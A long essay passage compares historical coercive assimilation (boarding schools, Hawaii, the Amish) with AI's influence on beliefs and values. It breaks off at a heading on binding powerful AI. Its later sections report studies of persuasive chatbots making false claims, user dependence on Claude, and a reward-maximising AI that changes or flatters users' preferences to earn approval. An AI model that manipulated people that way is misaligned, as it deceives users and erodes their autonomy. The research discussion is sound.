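From the late 1870s, the United States government took Native American children from their reservations to distant boarding schools, for up to five years at a time. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the best-known school in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879 and considered himself the Indians' friend, described the aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man". School staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and forbade their languages and religions. Daniel Moya, of Pojoaque Pueblo in New Mexico, says in Harvard Magazine's *Indian Boarding Schools, Then and Now* that staff beat his grandparents and made them eat soap whenever they spoke their own language.

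The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) counts 417 federal schools, including those on reservations, and at least 973 children who died while attending them. Whether the policies failed depends on what one measures and in which generation, though Bryan Newland, who led the investigation, called their failure undeniable.

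Maruthiah (2024), in *Coercive Assimilation Policy and Ethnic Identification Across Generations*, compared neighbours who were different ages when recruiters first reached their reservation. A boy of 12 might have to go, while a neighbour of 22 was almost certainly too old. Because recruiters reached different reservations in different years, Maruthiah could allow for differences between reservations and for changes that affected everyone born in the same years.

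Men who had been young enough to go were 12 percentage points more likely both to speak English in 1910 and to have given a son a biblical or saint's name. Census takers, who decided a person's race for themselves, were 9 points more likely to record these men as White in 1920. The men gained little economically, and were no more likely to have work or to own a home.

In 1940, however, their sons were about 27 percentage points less likely to have a white wife than the sons of men who had been too old for the schools, and about 30 points less likely to appear in the census as White. Maruthiah interprets this as resistance. The reversal was stronger on reservations with a single tribe or band, where people could probably act together more easily. Former pupils were also more likely to join the Society of American Indians, the country's first civil rights group run by Native Americans.

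The evidence about the sons is weaker than the evidence about their fathers, because it covers only about 1,500 men from 20 reservations whom Maruthiah could trace through thirty years of censuses. The margin of error puts the marriage figure anywhere from roughly 9 to 45 points. Among the fathers, being the right age raised attendance by only 3 points at the four schools with usable records, which is too little to explain a 12-point rise in English. Many children probably went to other schools, and those who came home may have influenced people who never left.

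Canada modelled its residential schools on the American ones, and about 150,000 children attended them. In a 1991 survey, former pupils were ten years older on average than other Indigenous adults, and officials had tended to choose children from more traditional families. These differences may explain why former pupils were more likely to speak an Indigenous language at home, so the comparison doesn't show that the schools preserved culture. To address this problem, Feir (2013), in *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy*, used regional differences in how strongly the Catholic Church resisted closing its schools, which depended on what other religious institutions were nearby.

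By that method, attendance made people 8 percent less likely to speak an Indigenous language at home, 10 percent less likely to take part in traditional activities and 16 percent more likely to live outside Indigenous communities. It also made them about 15 percent more likely to have a job. The survey left out prisoners, homeless people and those who had died, so it may understate the harm. Feir also found signs that pupils at the most abusive schools lost the cultural connection without getting the economic benefit.

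Staff at residential schools punished Indigenous children for speaking their languages, but the children shared dormitories with other Indigenous children. Indigenous children who instead lived and went to school mainly with white people were, if anything, more assimilated. Feir concludes that the people around someone shape their culture more than force does.

The American schools had a lasting effect on language, even if the pupils' sons became more identifiably Indian. In *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2018), the economist Matthew Gregg found that reservations that sent away a larger share of their pupils between 1911 and 1932 now have more people who speak only English, as well as higher incomes. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's post of the same name (2017), Gregg warned that he was not endorsing coercion, because the first generation may have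 suffered harms that his data don't show.

Gregg's and Maruthiah's results are compatible if an identity is easier to recover than a language. A man who speaks no Lakota can still marry a Lakota woman, campaign for Indian rights and raise his son to be proud of his people, but he can't teach him the language.

### Paying people to change

Governments also made food and income depend on giving up old customs. Becky Little writes in an article for History.com that a 1902 order denied rations to men with long hair. In Canada after 1945, families who kept their children out of school could lose a substantial monthly allowance. Families with nothing else to live on had little choice but to comply.

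Milder rewards can change a whole community even when nobody is hungry. Suppose every family in a valley would like the old language to survive, but good jobs go to people who speak the national one. Raising one more child to speak the old language does almost nothing to save it, while fluency in the national language greatly improves that child's prospects. So each family may raise its children in the national language, and the old one dies out even though everyone wanted to keep it.

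Schools add to the pressure by deciding which language is useful for learning. In a national survey analysed by the sociologists Brod and McQuiston, nearly half of American Indian adults said they had not spoken English as children, though their schools taught only in English. One in four still used another language in daily life, but only about 5 percent had been able to use it at school.

Rewards can also backfire. From 1889 Sweden offered to pay for primary schools in Tornedalen, a poor, Finnish-speaking region on its northern border, if they taught only in Swedish. Parishes could refuse, but many struggled to pay for schools themselves. *Education, Language, and Identity* (Sandström, 2026) looked at people who lived within five kilometres of one of these schools when it opened. It compared those who were 12 or younger at the time with those already too old to attend, and made the same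 comparison in similar villages farther away. The younger group later gave their own children names that were about 6 percent less Swedish, on a scale based on how common each name was among Swedes compared with the minority.

The effect was strongest in places that had no teacher before, where parents who wanted a Finnish education for their children had nowhere else to send them. The reaction also seems to have been personal rather than communal, because the surrounding villages were moving towards Swedish names after the schools opened.

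Despite this reaction, people on the Swedish side of the border now mainly speak Swedish, and some speak Finnish as a second language. Giving a child a Finnish name carries very little risk, but bringing her up in a language that her school forbids may harm her prospects.

### Copying the successful

People also change because they admire someone. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is deference people give freely. They argue that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Learners flatter and defer to skilled people because this lets them stay close enough to learn.

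A learner often can't tell which habits made someone successful. A boy who wants to hunt like the best hunter in camp doesn't know whether the man's success comes from his arrows, his patience or the prayer he says at dawn, so he may copy all three. If the most successful people he has met are foreigners with steel knives and large ships, he may copy their prayers as well.

The theory is about rank among individuals, but a 2021 review by Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets applies it to whole societies. It concludes that large cultural changes in past societies came mainly from relations between them, including selective imitation as well as war.

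Japan's leaders copied Europe fairly indiscriminately at first. In the 1880s, ministers who wanted European guns and machinery also held balls in evening dress at a hall built for the purpose in Tokyo, partly because they hoped this would help them renegotiate their unequal trade treaties. The balls soon went out of fashion, but Japan kept its factories. It could sort the useful imports from the rest because its own government remained in charge.

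Imitation may change values more thoroughly than force because it gives people less to resist. Native American pupils at the Carlisle boarding school knew that the school was taking away their languages and customs, whereas a teenager who finds her grandparents' customs embarrassing and foreign ones exciting doesn't feel that she is losing anything.

### The Crow after the buffalo

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a different kind of loss in *Radical Hope* (2006), among the Crow people of what is now Montana. Until the 1880s, Crow men won honour mainly through war and hunting. One of the bravest things a warrior could do was plant a decorated stick, called a coup-stick, in the ground during battle and refuse to retreat beyond it. Then commercial hunters killed nearly all the buffalo, and the Crow moved onto a reservation, where the government stopped them from fighting their neighbours.

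In old age, the Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman, but he didn't want to talk about the reservation years. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

Since then he had farmed, run a shop and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear considers what the remark would mean if it expressed more than sadness. A man could still push a coup-stick into the soil, but without a battle this no longer counted as a brave act, or as anything in particular. Similarly, someone today can admire medieval knights and buy a horse and armour, but he can't become a knight in the sense they cared about.

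No one had to persuade the Crow to stop valuing courage in battle, because they no longer had any way to act on it. Raising boys to be warriors made no sense either, so the value was unlikely to reach the next generation. Lear doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups meant by his remark, which reached us through interpreters and Linderman's editing.

As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. Tribal elders took this to mean that the Crow should learn from white people and side with them. The Crow then scouted for the American army against the Lakota, their old enemies. They kept a reservation in their own country, though it was a small part of the land an 1851 treaty had recognised as theirs. Lear calls their attitude "radical hope", the confidence that a good life would be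 possible again although nobody could yet say what it would be like. He thinks Plenty Coups found a new kind of courage in facing that uncertainty.

### Hawaii gives up its own rules

Hawaii's rulers abolished the *kapu* system themselves, without being conquered and before any missionaries came. The system was a set of sacred prohibitions that upheld the rank of the chiefs and governed daily life. Men and women had to eat separately, women couldn't eat pork, bananas or coconuts, and breaking the rules could be punished by death. People ignored the rules while mourning a king, and his successor then restored them.

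Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, died in May 1819. His son Liholiho came under pressure from his mother, Keōpūolani, and from Kaʻahumanu, the old king's most powerful widow, to let the rules lapse. In November he ate with women at a public feast, then ordered the destruction of the temples and images. His cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms for the old religion and died in battle in December. The first American missionaries landed the following spring.

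Hawaiians had been watching foreigners break the kapu since Captain Cook arrived in 1778, and the gods had not punished the foreigners. Some Hawaiian women had eaten forbidden food on visiting ships and come to no harm. New diseases had killed many people, and the priests had been unable to stop the deaths. All this must have weakened belief, but it doesn't explain why the system fell when it did.

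Politics helps explain the timing. Kaʻahumanu governed alongside the new king, but the kapu barred her from the temples and the men's meals. Kekuaokalani, a rival, had inherited responsibility for the war god, so abolishing the god's worship also weakened him. The king's side won the fighting that followed partly because it had more guns, bought from foreign traders.

Contact changed the balance of power among Hawaiians by giving better arguments and weapons to people who already had reasons to dislike the kapu. Most commoners had no say in the decision to abandon it, and some went on honouring the old gods at home. When the missionaries arrived, the country had no official religion. Within a few years, Kaʻahumanu had become a Christian and was issuing laws based on the Ten Commandments.

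### What happened to languages

Nobody surveyed the beliefs of Hawaiians in 1819, or of most other past societies. Researchers who want to compare many peoples need something they can count, and their best records are of languages.

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) analysed 6,511 languages, over 90 percent of those spoken today. They classed 37 percent as at least threatened, meaning that these languages were losing first-language speakers or had none left. They then tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from climate to education policy, while accounting for the tendency of related and neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered.

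Five predictors held up consistently. A language was in more danger if it had

- few first-language speakers
- many endangered languages nearby
- a dense road network around it
- a national population with more years of schooling
- few other languages on its borders.

The last result is surprising because one might expect contact with other languages to endanger a language. Islands and mountains didn't protect languages either. Bromham and colleagues suggest that people who regularly meet speakers of other local languages often become multilingual without giving up their own. Roads, by contrast, may connect a village to towns, markets and central government. This fits the idea that contact with a much stronger society does more damage than contact with an equal, although the study didn't measure differences in power directly.

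Schooling predicted danger to languages better than national income did, so schooling probably isn't just a sign of economic development. Policies of teaching in minority languages made no clear difference worldwide, perhaps because they vary so much. The American Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, mainly used children's home languages as a bridge to English.

These are correlations, and the best model explains only 34 percent of the differences in endangerment. The schooling figures are national averages, which may differ greatly from a small minority's experience. The data describe present conditions, so they omit causes such as a massacre or a boarding school that destroyed a language a century ago. Lee, Siew and Ng (2022), in *The network nature of language endangerment hotspots*, also found that critically endangered languages tend to have similarly endangered neighbours,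 which suggests that the pressures are often regional.

Bromham and colleagues predict that, without intervention, the rate of language loss will at least triple within 40 years and at least 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by the end of the century. The forecast is based mostly on demographics, since a language that only adults speak now will have no first-language speakers once they die. The figure may be too low because it assumes that every language children are still learning properly will stay safe, or too high if communities succeed in teaching their languages to children again.

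Language is only a rough guide to values. In the late nineteenth century, decades after the old religion had ended, most Hawaiians were Christians who still used Hawaiian to read the Bible and their newspapers. The language declined steeply after 1896, when a government led by American settlers and their allies made English the language of the schools. By contrast, the movement that won Irish independence in 1922 worked mostly in English, but its supporters cared no less about being Irish.

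### Berry's four outcomes

The Canadian psychologist John Berry proposed a widely used way of sorting the results of contact. He asks whether members of a group want to keep their own culture, and whether they want to take part in the wider society. The answers give four outcomes:

| | Takes part in the wider society | Stays apart from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its own culture** | Integration | Separation |
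| **Gives up its own culture** | Assimilation | Marginalisation |

A Welsh speaker who works in English and brings up her children in Welsh is integrated. Pratt wanted his pupils to assimilate, but a pupil who came home unable to talk to his grandparents, and whom no white employer would hire, was marginalised.

Berry recommends integration because people who integrate tend to report better wellbeing. In 2021 the psychologists Kinga Bierwiaczonek and Jonas Kunst combined the existing studies and found only a weak connection between the two, which nearly disappeared in studies that followed people over time. Happier people may find it easier to get on with both cultures.

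Other critics, including the psychologist Floyd Rudmin, object to how researchers measure the categories. Many studies split their sample at the midpoint on each question. Someone strongly attached to both cultures can then count as marginalised because others in the sample are even more attached. Researchers using this method will find marginalised people in almost any group.

Berry's scheme also treats culture as a single thing that people keep or give up. Maruthiah's findings don't fit this view well, since the same schools that led men to speak English and use western names also seem to have strengthened their identity as Indians. Berry's outcomes are often called strategies, which suggests that people chose them. He acknowledges that a minority can integrate only if the majority lets it, but the children at Carlisle had no choice.

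### Conquerors who took on the culture of the conquered

Sometimes the stronger side changes more. Rome took control of Greece in the second century BC, but the Roman poet Horace later wrote that captive Greece had taken her savage conqueror captive. Educated Romans kept learning Greek, hiring or buying Greek tutors, and modelling their poetry and philosophy on Greek works.

The Manchu seized Beijing in 1644 and ruled China until 1912. Their subjects vastly outnumbered them, so they governed through Chinese officials selected by examinations on Confucian texts. By the late eighteenth century the emperor was complaining that his soldiers spoke poor Manchu. About ten million people in China identify as Manchu today, but only a handful grew up speaking Manchu.

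The influence went both ways. The Manchu made Chinese men shave their foreheads and wear a long plait, on pain of death. They also kept their own people in separate military units with hereditary privileges, and many historians now doubt that the Chinese ever simply absorbed them. The Greeks kept their culture and passed much of it on, but they lost their political independence, paying taxes to Rome and accepting its governors.

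In both cases, the conquerors' advantage was mainly military. The Greeks were ahead in philosophy and literature, and the Chinese knew how to run an enormous agricultural empire. The conquerors admired or needed what the weaker side had, which worked in its favour. A weaker party that was also behind in learning and administration would have much less that its rulers wanted to copy.

### How the Amish kept their children

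The Amish are a Christian group whose ancestors came to North America from Switzerland, Germany and Alsace, mostly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They numbered about 5,000 in 1900. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that there were about 400,000 in 2024, roughly double the number twenty years earlier. Few outsiders join, so nearly all the growth comes from their own children.

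An Amish couple has about six children on average, and around 85 percent of young people join the church as adults. At those rates, each generation is about two and a half times the size of the last. If couples had only two children, the same retention rate would shrink the community by 15 percent per generation. The community grows because most children accept its way of life and the birth rate more than makes up for those who leave.

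The Amish control how their children grow up. Most children attend small Amish schools, usually with an Amish teacher, and finish at about 14. They speak a German dialect at home and have Amish friends and neighbours. By Feir's reasoning, this should pass on the culture very effectively, since almost everyone around the child shares it.

Young Amish people usually decide whether to be baptised between about 18 and 22. Someone who leaves before baptism can normally keep seeing his family, but the church shuns members who leave afterwards. A young person with eight years of schooling, whose relatives are all Amish, also has a lot to lose by leaving. The retention rate therefore reflects how hard it is to leave as well as how much people want to stay.

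Each local Amish congregation decides which technologies its members may use, based on how they would affect family and community life. Many let a family keep a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the kitchen, where it would interrupt meals and replace visits. Members may accept a lift in a car but not own one, because owning cars would let people live and work far apart. The Amish can therefore adopt some of the stronger society's tools without all the habits that usually come with them. They have still changed a good deal, and in many settlements most men now work in workshops or construction rather than on farms.

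None of this would have been enough without a tolerant majority. The Amish who stayed in Europe had much the same beliefs, but they found it hard to buy land close together and often faced official restrictions. They gradually merged with other churches, and their last separate congregation in Germany merged in 1937.

Carlisle, where Pratt opened his school, is less than two hours' drive from Lancaster County, home to the oldest surviving Amish settlement. The United States took Native children from their parents but mostly let Amish parents raise theirs. One obvious difference is that settlers wanted Native land, whereas the Amish were European Christians who bought their farms. Another is that the Amish don't try to convert their neighbours or take over the government, so the majority gives up very little by tolerating them.

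Tolerance of the Amish had limits, and in the mid-twentieth century several states fined or jailed Amish fathers who refused to send their children to high school. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state couldn't make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade. The justices were impressed that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for generations, and said few other groups could make such a case.

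Public sympathy had already helped the Amish. In November 1965 officials in Iowa tried to bus Amish children to a state school, and a newspaper photographer took a picture of the children running into a cornfield. Readers across the country took the families' side, and the governor stopped the enforcement. The Amish, who refuse to use violence and seldom go to court, could not have stopped it themselves.

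## How AI systems already change what people think and want

Amish congregations decide together which technologies to allow in their homes, but most people adopt AI chatbots individually, one question at a time. *Who's in Charge?* reports that more than 800 million people use ChatGPT in a given week.

AI systems can change a person's opinions, writing or values. Suppose a woman supports a rent cap because she wants poor tenants to be able to stay in their homes. If a chatbot convinces her that a cap would reduce the supply of flats, her opinion of the policy changes but her values don't. If she lets a writing tool finish her letter to the council, the letter may sound less like her, even though her views haven't changed. Her values change only if she stops caring about the tenants. Researchers have mostly measured opinions and writing, which are much easier to observe than values.

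### Changing opinions in a nine-minute chat

The largest experiments so far tested whether AI could change opinions on British politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. For each persuasive chat, the researchers told a model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points further than a control group that had no persuasive chat. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

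Personal data and larger models, which many people worry will make AI very persuasive, had fairly small effects here. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added about 0.4 points on average, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6.

Training a model specifically to persuade could do more. A second program predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's opinion, and the system sent the best one. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so strong persuasion may not stay limited to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

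The models were most persuasive when told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. This suggests that the models mostly changed what people believed about a policy, rather than what they wanted from it. But the models' factual claims were often wrong, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

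### AI against world-champion debaters

People also change each other's minds, so the size of AI's effect is more informative when compared with a skilled human's. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI system. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals. The table shows how much each human group changed opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much more AI changed them.

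| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had every advantage the researchers could think of. They chose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued about policy in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

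The AI's lead came mainly from speed. It sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims barely affected whether people thought their partner had made things up.

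Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably changed how much they gave.

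These findings complicate LeCun's hope that personal AI assistants will protect everyone from manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a dispute have equally good AI, the companies that build it can decide which positions their models will argue for. But they add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals.

### Indian essays, American suggestions

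A writing tool can affect what people express without arguing for anything. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans were asked to write four short pieces in English, three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

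The suggestions saved both groups about a third of their time. They supplied about half the text in the Indians' pieces and two-fifths in the Americans'. On a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1, the similarity between Indian and American pieces was 0.48 when nobody used AI and 0.54 when everybody did. The writing shifted mostly towards American writing, though people also wrote more like others from their own country.

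The statistical test behind the similarity scores makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats each pair of pieces as separate evidence even though every piece appears in dozens of pairs. A second test, in which the researchers trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the text, is easier to interpret. With the leave requests, which mention no food or festivals, the program was right 83 percent of the time when people wrote alone and 60 percent when they used AI. Guessing "India" every time would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

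One Indian participant who wrote alone about Diwali, a Hindu festival, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with his family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, described family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, which would fit Christmas almost as well.

The evidence that anyone's preferences changed is weak. The first food the AI tool suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi as their favourite food, while three of the 36 who used AI mentioned it. But someone who wants to finish a two-dollar task may accept "sushi" without liking it any more than before. The researchers also tested people only once.

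But what people write can also change what they think over time. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards the views it expressed. A person who repeatedly approves sentences she wouldn't have written may come to agree with them.

### People who ask Claude for a verdict

Participants in an experiment talk to AI because someone pays them to. The Claude users in *Who's in Charge?* had come with problems of their own, during one week in December 2025. The researchers rated the risk to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions as mild, moderate or severe. Claude might tell a frightened man that he is right about a plot against him, for example, or write the break-up message that he sends his girlfriend. A user who occasionally asks what Claude thinks about a moral question counts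 as a mild case of distorted value judgement. A severe case is someone who regularly hands over moral decisions and says things like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude and employs two of the study's authors, published these approximate rates:

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
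| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but if people have 100 million conversations with chatbots a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean that someone hands over much of their moral judgement in about 48,000 of them. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on Claude, as when a user said he couldn't get through the day without it.

The ratings call for some caution because another copy of Claude made them. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose test because the scale has only four levels, including "none".

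The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,000, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,500, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, and some of these users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. The researchers found no case in this sample where someone's value judgements had clearly moved away from their own values. This is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a change only if the user noticed it and told Claude in the same conversation.

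Users asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and it answered instead of helping them work out what they thought. Claude rarely pushed its views, and users seldom objected to its answers. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users seemed to regret what they had done or decided, but above average when they had adopted a false belief and apparently never realised it.

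The share of risky conversations in the rated sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose within individual subjects such as relationships, so a change in what people discuss can't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether any person became more dependent over time.

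### When an AI can change the preferences it serves

Companies often train AI systems to do whatever earns approval, which is a problem if a system can earn it by changing what people like. Suppose a video app earns a reward each time a viewer enjoys something. It can find videos he already likes, or it can gradually change his taste to favor the videos it has plenty of. If changing his taste is easier, the app may learn to do that as it gets better at earning rewards, even though nobody intended it.

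*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Models of AI decisions usually include a fixed *reward function*, a rule that gives each action a score. In this paper, the rule depends on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can then get different scores, depending on which version of the person scores it.

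Their simplest example has two states of mind. Bob starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him a conspiracy video, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves or returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores each video at −100, and the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. To keep the sums simple, suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. Over ten steps, the totals depend on whose preferences count:

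| Preferences the AI serves | Do nothing ten times | Show ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 0 | 800 |
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

An AI that serves whatever a person wants at the time, which seems respectful, can still do better by changing what the person wants. With Bob, it loses 100 on the first video, which he still dislikes, and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so it is ahead from the third video onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can score higher per step on average with the changed person than with the original one, then changing the person becomes the best plan once the AI looks far enough ahead, because the loss is temporary and the gain continues for as long as the person stays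 changed.

Serving Bob's original preferences gives the right answer here only because he started using the AI before he believed in conspiracies. If he had started afterwards, it would keep showing him videos and would draw him back in if he lost interest on his own. Asking him again every month wouldn't help, because he would ask for more videos each time.

Serving someone's original preferences can also lead him into a life he dislikes. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him, and he becomes one. He dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps urging him on because it still acts on his original preference.

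People often judge best in hindsight, which is a reason to make an AI's goal satisfying their final preferences. But this goal also gives the AI the strongest reason to interfere with those preferences. A single video is enough to make interfering worthwhile, because it turns Bob into someone who is glad he saw it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this last goal, since people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can get a good rating by being helpful or by flattering the reader into thinking it was helpful. The higher approval for risky conversations with Claude shows how such an incentive could arise. But *Who's in Charge?* also tested a program of the kind developers use to predict human ratings during training. On 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement, choosing the answers this program scored highest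 did not make that behaviour much more or less common.

Five less obvious fixes fail too:

- **Look only one step ahead.** This would protect Bob, because the first video costs more than it earns. But it favours clickbait, which pleases people today and makes them trust the service less tomorrow.
- **Use the preferences the person would have developed without AI.** The AI then can't help anyone do better than that, and it may still push Derek into poetry.
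- **Forbid any effect on preferences.** In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, this leaves the AI unable to do anything. It would also rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does.
- **Let someone decide which preferences are the right ones.** Then everything depends on who decides, and serving the chosen preferences may still change the person into someone who no longer holds them.
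- **Act only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to doing nothing.** The two Bobs disagree completely, so the AI would have to do nothing.

Manipulation and education can be mathematically identical, so telling them apart requires a separate standard for which changes are legitimate. Suppose the AI ignored the conspiracy theorist's preferences because its videos had created them. If the videos were piano lessons, which a boy hates at first and later loves, the numbers could be exactly the same, and the AI would have to ignore his later love of the piano too. Yet most parents would want the lessons to continue.

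All this describes what a system would do if it maximised its reward perfectly. It doesn't show that any chatbot now plans to change its users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even though nobody has a complete theory of how to do it.

### Where people resist, and where AI corrects them

The writing experiment gives some evidence that people resist an AI tool's suggestions when a subject matters to them. The first festival the tool suggested was always Christmas, yet 31 of the 36 Indians who saw its suggestions wrote about something else, almost the same share as among Indians who wrote without the tool. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested. So the suggestions changed how people described Diwali much more than whether they chose it.

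The proposals debated in the persuasion experiments were probably less central to people's lives. The debaters had picked the ten proposals because they expected to argue them well, so people could presumably change their minds about them. Of those who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to a human. The experiments didn't test how many people would give up their religion or their loyalty to a friend after a 14-minute chat. Knowledge gave people some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among those who already knew more about the issue.

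Hackenburg and colleagues also cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), by Ethan Landes and others, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stances.

AI can also make beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Thomas Costello and others in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up after two months. If facts persuade people, a truthful chatbot can leave them better informed, and a person who gives up a false belief can better act on her values. But Costello and others showed in 2026 that language models can use the same technique to convince people of conspiracy theories. People can't easily tell whether a chatbot is informing or misleading them, so the result depends largely on whoever trains and instructs the model.

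### If the gap were much larger

The AI in the persuasion experiments wasn't much wiser than the debaters, since it could only match them when limited to their speed. A speed advantage is limited by how many claims people can read in a quarter of an hour. An AI that understood a person better than she understood herself would have a different kind of advantage, which wouldn't depend on sending more words. The tiny benefit from personal information in the 2025 experiments shows that the models of that time made little use of what they knew about people, but not how much a more capable system could do.

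Trends in current models give only a rough idea of how persuasive future models will be, because they can't predict the effect of an ability that no current model has. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, which is far from mind control. The AI persuaders of 2026 moved opinions by about 13 points, only slightly more than the best models of 2025, although the two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups.

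Repeated contact may matter more than any single conversation. If each chat had a lasting effect of 2 points, ten chats on the same subject would move someone by 20 points if the effects added up, but by close to 2 if the later chats mostly repeated the first. The follow-up doesn't show which is more likely, because participants usually discussed each issue only once. People who use the same assistant for years will have thousands of conversations with it, most of them not about politics and very few designed to persuade.

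These changes may also become harder to detect, because experiments compare people AI has influenced with people it hasn't, and there will be fewer uninfluenced people to study. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe a related problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. Researchers can use a language model trained on older texts to forecast what political partisans will say in a later crisis, because the texts record how people think. But if those people now write and argue with the help of similar models, AI is changing the thinking that researchers are trying to forecast. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that, as a result, forecasts of a culture's future get worse even as descriptions of its present get better.

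The experiments also tested only adults and followed them for at most ten months. In the boarding schools and among the Amish, the people around someone in childhood mattered most. Unlike an adult whose opinion moves by 13 points, a child who learns from the start to write, argue and settle quarrels with an AI system's help has no earlier opinion to drift back to. Surveying her before and after a conversation would not reveal anything unusual.

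## Whether law, promises and oversight can bind a stronger agent

Hume expected the strong to respect the property and promises of the weak only where breaking the rules would cost them something. But weaker parties often restrain stronger ones. A tenant can take a property company to court, and an elected government can dismiss a general who commands the whole army. These restraints work because the company and the general expect other people to back the rules. An AI that became more powerful than everyone else might not expect that, and it would have made its promises before it gained that power.

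### Promises from a growing power

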